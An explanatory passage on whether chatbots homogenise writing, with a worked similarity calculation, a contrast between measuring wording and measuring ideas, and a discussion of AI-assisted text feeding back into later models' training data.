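Even if chatbots eventually make writing much more uniform, an early study could find almost no change. Suppose two texts on the same subject have an average similarity of 0.66 if people wrote one or both of them, and 0.86 if a chatbot wrote both. When chatbots write a fifth of all texts, both texts come from chatbots in only 4 per cent of pairs, so the average similarity rises to just 0.668. When chatbots write four-fifths of all texts, the share of such pairs is 64 per cent and the average is 0.788.

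The answer can also depend on whether a study measures wording or ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues report that college applicants' personal statements are growing more varied in wording but more alike in ideas. If they are right, a study of the wording would reach the opposite conclusion from a study of the ideas.

The two routes can also reinforce each other. Peter and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which models make people's writing more alike and later models learn from that writing. Padmakumar and He had raised the same concern in 2023. Text that people write with a chatbot's help is especially hard to keep out of training data because it is unlabeled and much of the wording may be the person's own, so it would enter the next model's training as human writing.
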